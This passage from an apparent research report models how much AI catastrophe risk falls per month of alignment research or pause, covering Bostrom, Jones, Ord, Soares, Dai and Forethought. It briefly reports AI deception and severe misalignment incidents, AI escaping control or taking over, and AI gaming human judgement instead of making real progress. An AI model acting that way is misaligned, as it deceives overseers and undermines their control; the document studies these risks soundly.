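The launch date is the deadline in the race, so P(t) is q times the chance that the work is still unfinished at t. The fall in P(t) over any period is q times the chance that researchers finish in that period. Dividing the fall by P(t) cancels q, so the annual rate is the chance that researchers finish in the next year, given that they haven't finished yet. Assuming a rate of 10 percent a year implies a median completion date 6.6 years away. Apart from zero, the lowest rate Bostrom tries is 0.1 percent, which implies a median of 693 years, and the highest is 99 percent, which implies less than two months. He admits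 that some of these values may be unrealistically extreme but includes them to cover the full range of possibilities.

With a constant rate, the percentage reduction in risk also doesn't depend on the deadline forecast. If the two dates are independent and all research comes a month earlier, the total risk falls by the same 0.87 percent whether a forecaster expects AGI in 2027 or in 2050. If she puts the total risk at 30 percent, the month lowers it by 0.26 percentage points.

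### How long to wait

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, which he represents as a constant yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate, m₁, is 1/1,400 a year. The launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is

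t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

If the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 or less, they should launch at once. The waiting times in the next table come from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | First month's fall from a 50% risk | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 points | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
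| 10% | 0.44 points | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.8 points | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The second column is our arithmetic. For a starting risk of 95 percent and a rate of 1 percent, the published table has 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

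When the starting risk is high, the wait is longest if risk falls slowly. Fast research soon removes most of the danger, leaving little reason to keep waiting. But when the starting risk is moderate and risk falls very slowly, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile.

The monthly figure explains the whole table. At the best launch date, one more month of waiting removes exactly as much risk as it costs, which gives

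rP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁

The left side is the yearly fall in risk. The right side is the yearly chance that a person dies while waiting, counted only in cases where the launch would have gone well, minus the small chance of dying after a launch. We divided by 12 to get monthly figures. To be worthwhile, a month of waiting has to remove at least 0.19 percentage points when the risk is 5 percent, 0.10 when it is 50 percent and 0.04 when it is 80 percent (our arithmetic). Research that lowers risk by 1 percent of its current level each year removes 0.04 points in the first month from a 50 percent risk, which is too little, but 0.07 from an 80 percent risk, which is enough.

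If risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 50 percent a year, the first month removes 2.8 percentage points. A year later, a month removes 1.4 points, and at the best launch date, after 3.9 years, it removes only 0.19. If risk falls by 10 percent a year instead, the reduction from a month shrinks from 0.44 to 0.16 points over 9.4 years. A model that assumes risk falls very fast can therefore give a month a high value only for a short time.

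Bostrom's model seems to overstate how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right life expectancy, but it spreads deaths evenly over the years, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. Bostrom mentions that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.76 percent of the world's population a year, less than a third of the rate in his model. With the actual death rate, when the risk is low, a month of waiting would need to reduce it by only about 0.06 percentage points to be worthwhile (our arithmetic). This is close to the minimum that the supporter of a two-year pause calculated.

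The model's optimal delay depends heavily on values. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the optimal delay is zero. If people discount future years of life by 3 percent a year, it is 29 years, because the distant years they might gain count for less. If life after AGI is also twice as good, it is zero again. In all three cases, the first month of waiting lowers the risk by 0.04 percentage points.

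In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected to combining a focus on existing people with a narrow view of what they want. He argued that besides long and good lives for themselves, most people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that leaving this out makes an early launch look too attractive. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's standpoint as the whole of ethics, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view and so is worth working out separately. He added that concern for one's children favours a later launch, while concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. The wish for humanity to survive would need its own analysis, which he had set aside.

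According to that reply, the exercise is worthwhile, but nobody should read the waiting times as advice. People who care about humanity's survival would consider a much smaller monthly fall in risk enough reason to wait. The objection doesn't change the fall itself, which depends only on p₀ and g.

### A short pause once AGI exists

Bostrom expects the rate to change over time, so in a more detailed model he divides the time before launch into phases. In phase 1, before a company could deploy AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know which methods will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can test the real system and use it to work on safety. He therefore assumes a burst of rapid progress (phase 2a), followed by a year of fairly fast progress (2b), several years at about the phase 1 pace (2c) and very slow progress after that (2d).

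The next table follows one of his eight scenarios, in which AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent.

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the start of the phase | Fall in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 10% | 50% | 0.44 points |
| 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 29.5% | 2.8 points |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 20.6% | 0.49 points |
| 2c | 5 years | 10% | 15.4% | 0.13 points |
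| 2d | Unlimited | 2% | 9.1% | 0.015 points |

(The last two columns are our arithmetic.)

In this scenario the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives and launch at the end of phase 2b, when the risk is about 15 percent. Across all the scenarios, the pauses he recommends range from zero to 6.3 years, and most are shorter than two years. If the decision-maker could also speed up phase 1, the best plan would often be to reach AGI sooner and use some of the time saved for a pause, because a month in phase 2a reduces the risk much more than a month in phase 1.

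These recommendations depend heavily on the assumed lengths of the phases. By our count, 32 of the 44 recommended pauses end exactly when phase 2a, 2b or 2c does. If the burst of progress lasted a year instead of 3.6 months, many of the pauses would change too. He argues that the phases will come in this order because researchers will solve the easiest problems first, but he has no data on how long each phase will last or how fast risk will fall during it.

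A fixed schedule also leaves out what people learn while they wait. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its current risk. The decision-maker launches sooner after passes and later after failures. With AGI five years away and the same rates as in the table, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. Pausing for 3 years in every case, without tests, would lower the average risk to about 12.9 percent. The other 1.4 points of the reduction come from giving the extra time to the systems that need it most (our arithmetic).

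### Other dangers during a delay

For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, the downside of delaying superintelligence is the existential risk that builds up from other sources in the meantime. In a 2022 essay that compares this risk with the benefit of delay, the author guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would remove one percentage point. At that pace, eliminating the risk would take 50 years, and a month of research would remove 0.083 points (our arithmetic). The author called both guesses very uncertain.

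For dangers other than AI, the essay uses estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and the like add about 0.003 points of existential risk a year, roughly 300 times less than a year of research removes. New technologies such as engineered viruses together carry a much larger risk, about 8 percent this century. If that risk is spread evenly, it adds 0.007 points a month, so a month's delay still lowers the total risk by 0.076 points. If most of the 8 percent fell within a single decade, each month of that decade would add about 0.07 points and cancel most of the benefit (our arithmetic). The essay concludes that a year's delay would probably help but a delay of centuries would not.

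This comparison assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end all the other dangers. If some would remain, waiting adds less risk. Finishing the research a month earlier avoids this added risk altogether.

The assumed downside of waiting affects the best length of a delay much more than it affects the value of a month. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is 9.4 years. If the only downside of waiting were the 8 percent risk per century from other technologies, the best wait would be about 39 years (our arithmetic).

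A reader of the 2022 essay doubted that the risk would fall in a straight line. The reader thought that reducing it from 2 percent to 1 percent would take much longer than reducing it from 50 to 49, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. The author answered that more researchers, and research on systems closer to the dangerous ones, would offset diminishing returns. The reader's exception fits the log-uniform model, in which the risk falls in a straight line if the total work grows by a constant percentage each year. If that growth is 25 percent a year, a straight-line decline lasting 50 years implies that alignment could need up to about 70,000 times the work done so far (our arithmetic).

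### Buying the decline with money

The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies a proportional decline to money instead of time. In his model the risk after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove and α measures how effective the spending is. His baseline is a risk of 1 percent over ten years, half of it removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.

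On these inputs, the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. A month of this programme would lower the risk by 0.0045 percentage points at the start and 0.0015 at the end (our arithmetic). The figures are low because spending can remove at most half a percentage point of risk.

Jones has evidence for how much people would pay for safety. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, and during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when faced with a death risk of about 0.3 percent. This evidence doesn't show how much risk a dollar of research removes, so he tries values from almost useless to almost perfectly effective, giving each the same probability. Across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP, but it is zero in a third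 of them, mostly because the risk is very small or spending hardly reduces it.

His model puts a very low value on research at its present scale. With American GDP at about $29 trillion, his baseline implies that a month of funding at the 2026 rate of $154 million reduces the risk by 0.000002 points. Cook and Corlouer's model gave about 0.13 points, roughly 70,000 times as much (our arithmetic). His lower starting risk can explain at most a factor of 200. Most of the rest comes from the assumed returns to the first dollars. With an exponential decline, the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the thousandth billion, while Cook and Corlouer assume steeply diminishing returns. Because the field spends less than 0.01% of GDP, this assumption determines the estimate, and neither model has data to support it.

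In an earlier paper, Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow much faster. Another writer later added the option of a pause. In this version, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction each year it runs, and a six-month pause beforehand lowers this to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Each month of the pause therefore lowers the total risk by 0.14 to 0.28 percentage points if the AI runs for 20 years, but by only 0.008 to 0.017 points if it runs for one year (our arithmetic). The drawback is that people wait longer for economic growth.

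In another version, the yearly risk falls by about 10 percent for each year of pausing, which matches one of Bostrom's middle rates. The writer chose these reductions as illustrations and warned that a pause without more investment in safety would probably not make AI safer. The published table of best pauses is also unreliable, because the program sometimes returned a plan that was better than similar plans but not the best overall. The writer found this error in August 2025, and the corrected program's best plans include a pause in more cases.

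### What a constant rate assumes about difficulty

If risk falls at a constant proportional rate, the completion date of the research must follow an exponential distribution. This is the only distribution in which unfinished work always has the same chance of being finished in the next month. The expected time remaining is therefore the same no matter how many years researchers have already spent.

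If research output is constant, the required work must also follow an exponential distribution. If the total work done grows by a steady percentage instead, the required work must follow the Pareto distribution that Cotton-Barratt derived for a forecaster with no idea of the scale of a problem. The yearly rate r is then α multiplied by the growth rate of the total work. With growth of 25 percent a year, a 10 percent decline in risk corresponds to an α of 0.47, which gives even odds of solving alignment by the time total work reaches about 4.3 times its current level (our arithmetic). A less hopeful α of 0.1 gives a decline of 2.2 percent a year.

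The lognormal and log-uniform distributions do not produce a constant rate. The table below shows the percentage by which the remaining risk falls in the next month under each of them and under an exponential distribution.

| Time spent without finishing | Exponential, 10% a year | Lognormal, median 70 months, width 1.0 | Log-uniform, 1 to 1,000 times the work so far, 25% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
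| None | 0.87% | 0.001% | 0.27% |
| 1 year | 0.87% | 0.75% | 0.28% |
| 4 years | 0.87% | 1.2% | 0.31% |
| 10 years | 0.87% | 0.97% | 0.40% |
| 20 years | 0.87% | 0.71% | 0.76% |
| 30 years | 0.87% | 0.57% | 8.7% |

(Our arithmetic.)

With the log-uniform distribution, the risk falls by the same number of percentage points each month. As the remaining risk shrinks, the share of it removed each month rises, slowly at first and then steeply as the field approaches the upper bound. With the lognormal, that share starts near zero, peaks after about three and a half years and then declines, because a problem still unsolved by then is probably a hard one.

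Between one year and twenty, the lognormal rate stays within about 40 percent of the constant one, so assuming a constant rate does little harm there. If q = 1 and the launch is 14 months away, gaining a month reduces the risk by about 0.8 percentage points under both distributions. For a launch in three months, the reduction is 0.85 points under the exponential but only 0.13 under the lognormal. An exponential forecast always makes the coming month the most likely one for researchers to finish in, so it doesn't suit anyone who thinks, as Kokotajlo does, that alignment will probably take more than a year.

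## Whether early or late months count for more

In the doubling example, the field's output grows 76-fold by the deadline only because the number of research hours grows. An hour of research today is as useful as an hour in 2033. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) gives one reason to think that later hours are worth more and four reasons to work sooner.

Ord's reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help against it. Somebody who starts early may spend a decade on the wrong part of the problem, or on something that later tools would have made easy. Starting early also has advantages. A change of course saves more effort the sooner it comes, and new skills can be used for longer. Early work can also bring in people and money, and Ord thinks an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred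 hours of later work. Lastly, some research has serial depth, meaning that its stages must be done one after another.

Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. If both are right, two kinds of early work can differ in value by a factor of a hundred. But the two kinds overlap, since doing interesting research also attracts researchers, as one reader pointed out, whereas people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk.

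When he wrote, surveys of AI experts gave median dates of 2040 and 2050 for human-level AI, so he recommended spending a decade building the field before doing most of the specialist research. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for the end of 2027 is right, that research should be happening now.

Paul Christiano gave a similar number for alignment research in a February 2023 comment on Conjecture's *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023). He guessed that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe, though he thought the average difference was smaller. In the March and April example, a month's extra work today reduced the risk by 0.0026 percentage points. If each hour of that work is also only a tenth as useful as an hour near the deadline, it brings completion forward by about one hour instead of ten, and the reduction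 falls to 0.00026 points, or 2.6 microdooms (our arithmetic). This adjustment applies only if the 76-fold growth measures effort, because growth in results would already include the increase in each hour's usefulness.

A month's delay at the end keeps its full value, because it adds a month when time is most useful. Christiano argued that faster AI progress does less harm than it seems to, because later time is more useful. If faster progress now removes a year but slows later progress enough to add back half a year, and later years are twice as useful, the gain offsets the loss. He still thought faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since about GPT-3, but he saw a fair chance that he would later change his mind, because safety work in 2023 might turn out to have made little difference.

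### Work for an early deadline

The case for early work is stronger if the deadline itself might be early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared research useful if AI came within 20 years with research useful if it came in the 50 years after that. Many people will have time to prepare for late AI, but only those already working can prepare for early AI. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total that the problem will receive, so

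Value of work for early AI / value of work for later AI = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

where S is early AI, L is later AI, p is the probability of each, n is how relevant today's work would be, and r is all the work done before the deadline. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to later (p_S / p_L) | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
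| Relevance of today's work, early to later (n_S / n_L) | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to early (r_L / r_S) | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, later to early | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The first three medians multiply to 3.3, so work for early AI was about three times as valuable as work for later AI, even though early AI was thought to be less than a quarter as likely. A second version assumes the favourable case in which extra work moves the field's whole growth curve ahead, so only the probabilities and the work done so far matter. Their medians multiply to 0.66, which makes work for later AI about 1.5 times as valuable.

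Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two versions and took the result as only weak support for more work on early AI. The estimates varied so much that combining the lowest three in the first version gives 0.12, while combining the highest three gives 153 (our arithmetic). He also suspected that people avoid preparing for early AI because their work will look like a waste of time if AI doesn't come early.

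His early period ends in 2035, which many forecasters now consider a likely time for advanced AI. By our arithmetic, if early and later AI were equally likely and nothing else changed, work aimed at early AI would be worth 15 times as much in the first version and three times as much in the second.

### Research that extra people can't speed up

Both versions assume that twice as many people do twice as much research. Nate Soares thinks this is false for the part of alignment that matters most. In his toy example, alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if that research completes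 all 900 years of the parallel work.

With these numbers, four people on the long pieces and 36 on the rest would finish everything in 25 years. Each added researcher would bring the finish date forward until there were 40, and a 41st would not speed up the work (our arithmetic).

This can make the usual conversion from extra work to months too high or too low. Under that conversion, one researcher's extra month in a field of 1,100 people whose output will grow 76-fold by the deadline brings completion forward by about half a minute (our arithmetic). If every long piece already has someone working on it, even half a minute is too high. But if nobody has started the piece that will finish last, a researcher who begins it a month sooner may bring completion forward by a whole month. The value of extra work then depends mostly on whether people can identify the neglected piece.

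Soares expects the serial part of alignment research to be theoretical. A field may have to build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in them, can improve on them. He doubts that a larger team would have developed general relativity faster than Einstein did. Research on how existing AI systems behave is much easier to divide among people.

Soares's readers objected that he took his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, where work is unusually serial. Engineering often speeds up when many people join, as in wartime. One reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve. Another participant in the discussion of Conjecture's post rejected the distinction between serial alignment work and parallel capabilities work, and said that Soares had given no real evidence for it. Ord was less certain about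 serial depth than about his other considerations, and the business examples he knew of involved delays of about two years.

Serial research affects the value of a month only if the time it still needs is close to the time left. On a 14-month deadline, people can't finish a piece that needs 25 more years of their work, so starting it a month sooner doesn't help. But the AI researchers in Kokotajlo's scenario think a hundred times as fast as people, so they would do 25 years of thinking in three months (our arithmetic). Experiments and training runs might not speed up nearly as much.

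### Research done by AI

AI systems already do some alignment research. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic built agents that proposed ideas and ran experiments on how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers, and Anthropic took this as a sign that automating this kind of research is already practical.

In August Anthropic reported a broader test, in which its model Claude tried to correct ten alignment failures, such as deception. Claude found fixes for all ten that improved the target scores without making the models less capable. The best fixes also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had worked with. For deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for human researchers.

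These results don't show how many months of research AI can save. Closing four times as much of a gap isn't the same as working four times as fast. Researchers had also already turned each failure into a score that an agent could improve by trial and error, and nobody has such a score for whether an AI will remain under control once it is able to escape. Existing tests can miss serious problems. After several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe.

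If AI does take over much of the research, most of the increase in the field's output will come near the end, so extra work today will be worth less. Suppose AI multiplies output at the deadline by ten, on top of the 76-fold growth in the example. A month's extra work today then brings completion forward by about an hour, the same as under Christiano's factor of ten. If Kokotajlo's billion copies all work on alignment at a hundred times human speed, without getting in each other's way, the extra month brings completion forward by three hundredths of a second (our arithmetic, for a field of 1,100 people today).

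Work that lets people trust AI researchers sooner is an exception. If copies of these AIs can't start until somebody finds a way to check their results, finding it a month earlier moves all their research forward by a month. Under Leike's plan to build AI researchers just trustworthy enough to take over alignment research, this would be the most valuable kind of early work.

### Why the two dates move together

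Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models can speed up alignment research as much as they already speed up the development of their successors. If they can, the deadline for alignment research and its completion date both move earlier after a breakthrough in automated research and later after a disappointment.

The two dates are also linked because researchers can study dangerous systems properly only when such systems are close. Christiano expected safety investment to rise as the risks became more immediate, so money and attention would come earlier if the deadline did. A race between companies could instead bring the deadline forward while taking people away from safety work.

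If the date alignment research finishes is strongly linked to the date dangerous AI arrives, the last months matter far more than the months before them. Suppose both dates come after a milestone, when AI becomes able to do most alignment research, and the interval from the milestone to each date has a standard deviation of six months. If the intervals are independent, the gap between the two dates has a standard deviation of about 8.5 months, whether the milestone comes in 2027 or 2045. If the mean gap is zero and q is 100 percent, saving a month between the milestone and the end of the research reduces the risk by 4.7 percentage points. If the research is expected to finish two years after dangerous AI arrives, saving that month reduces the risk by only 0.09 points (our arithmetic). A month of human research done today may hardly shorten the time from the milestone to the end of the research.

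The participant who disagreed with Soares also estimated how much of the benefit of safety research is lost because the research can itself bring the deadline forward. The commenter put safety researchers at 1 to 10 percent of all AI researchers and thought they might advance capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on them directly. The commenter also rated a month of faster capabilities as ten times as harmful as a month of faster safety research is helpful, because all other preparation loses that month too. On these figures, the side effect cancels 1 to 10 percent of the benefit, and the commenter's best guess was about 1 percent. If safety researchers instead advanced capabilities ten times as much as they would by working on them directly, as some people in the field seem to believe, the side effect would cancel the whole benefit or outweigh it several times over (our arithmetic).

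### Whether a longer pause is worth more per month

Each further month of a pause may help more or less than the one before. With the logarithmic returns we assumed for the two-year pause, the first month was worth by far the most. A commenter on Soares's argument similarly valued each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and building a strong superintelligence at 0.5 to 1 percent of the future. A month added to a one-year interval is then worth 0.06 to 0.12 percent, and a month added to a two-year interval half as much (our arithmetic).

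On the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill wondered whether he and Wei Dai, who favours a long pause, disagreed because Dai thought short pauses achieve very little. Dai replied that his main point didn't depend on this, but gave reasons why the value of a month might grow as a pause goes on. A long pause might allow people to raise human intelligence, and each new generation would then speed up the work. Humanity might also need a certain amount of progress before it could make a good decision about AI at all, and the last step before that point would then be worth an enormous amount.

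His other reason is that a good future may require people to solve several problems, all of them correctly. He compares

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

with f(x)⁴. If x is the length of the pause in years, f is the chance of solving one problem. It starts at 50 percent, and the chance of failure halves every ten years. This is Bostrom's constant rate of decline, at about 6.7 percent a year. The chance of solving four such problems is f⁴ if they are independent.

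| Pause so far | One problem solved | Gain from the next month | All four solved | Gain from the next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.29 points | 6% | 0.15 points |
| 10 years | 75% | 0.14 points | 32% | 0.24 points |
| 20 years | 88% | 0.07 points | 59% | 0.19 points |
| 30 years | 94% | 0.04 points | 77% | 0.12 points |

(Our arithmetic.)

If there is only one problem to solve, each month is worth less than the one before, but if there are four, the value of a month rises for ten years and then falls. At first, solving one of the four rarely helps, because the other three are probably still unsolved. Later, the other three are likely enough to have been solved that progress on the fourth matters.

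For N problems, the gain per unit of time is N × f^(N−1) × f′, where f′ is the rate at which f rises. The gain is greatest when the chance of failing at a given problem has fallen to 1/N. With these numbers, a month is most valuable after 20 years if there are eight problems, but its value falls from the beginning if there are only two.

A short pause still helps if there are four problems. The first year raises the chance of solving all of them by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 if there is only one problem, and ten years add about 25 points in both cases. But the second decade adds 27 points with four problems and only 12.5 with one (our arithmetic). If a single insight would solve all four, they behave like one problem, and the first months are again the most valuable. Dai was also thinking of everything needed for a nearly ideal future, which is much more than keeping AI under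 control, so his N is probably larger than the N for the kind of catastrophe this report covers.

MacAskill also proposed getting AI to work on these problems months earlier than it otherwise would. Dai thought this could backfire badly, because people can check progress on them only with their own judgement, and it may be easier for AI to game that judgement than to make real progress.

### Which deadlines to plan for

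Someone deciding where to put extra effort also has to choose which deadlines to plan for. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares what effort achieves in worlds where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each world is. Effort seems to achieve more on short timelines, because fewer people are working on the problem and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. But longer timelines leave more time for money and knowledge to grow, and for people to learn what will help.

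Forethought also multiplies the reduction in risk by how good the future would be without a takeover. Its two estimators put that value 29 and 54 percent higher for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Removing one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 world is therefore worth about as much as removing 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. They expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045, which lowers the value again. They warn that they could easily have reached a different ranking with a slightly different model, or on another day.

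We can test this hurdle with the lognormal forecast of the completion date. We treat the end of 2027 and the end of 2035, about 14 and 110 months away, as known deadlines. The table assumes a width of 1.0, a q of 100 percent and research output that grows by 25 percent a year.

| Median completion | What is added | Deadline end of 2027 | Deadline end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 months | A month earlier | 0.78 | 0.33 |
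| 70 months | A month's extra work today | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 120 months | A month earlier | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 120 months | A month's extra work today | 0.22 | 0.05 |

(Our arithmetic, in percentage points.)

For people who can start work now, the 2027 deadline easily meets the threshold in both cases, because the field will have grown so much by 2035 that an extra month of work today will hardly matter then. Forethought reaches the same conclusion for direct work by people who already know the field.

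Donors can invest their money and spend it later. If it grows as fast as the field, the sum that buys a month's output today will still buy a month's output in 2035, so the rows for a month earlier apply. In those rows, 2027 still counts for more at a median of 70 months, but 2035 counts for more at 120 months. Keeping up with the field would take a return of 25 percent a year, which is a lot to expect, and at lower returns the money buys less than a full month. Forethought nevertheless favours dates near 2035 for donors, since tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well by the end of 2027. A slower transition would also give donors more time to hire as many AI researchers that people can keep under control as their money will pay for.
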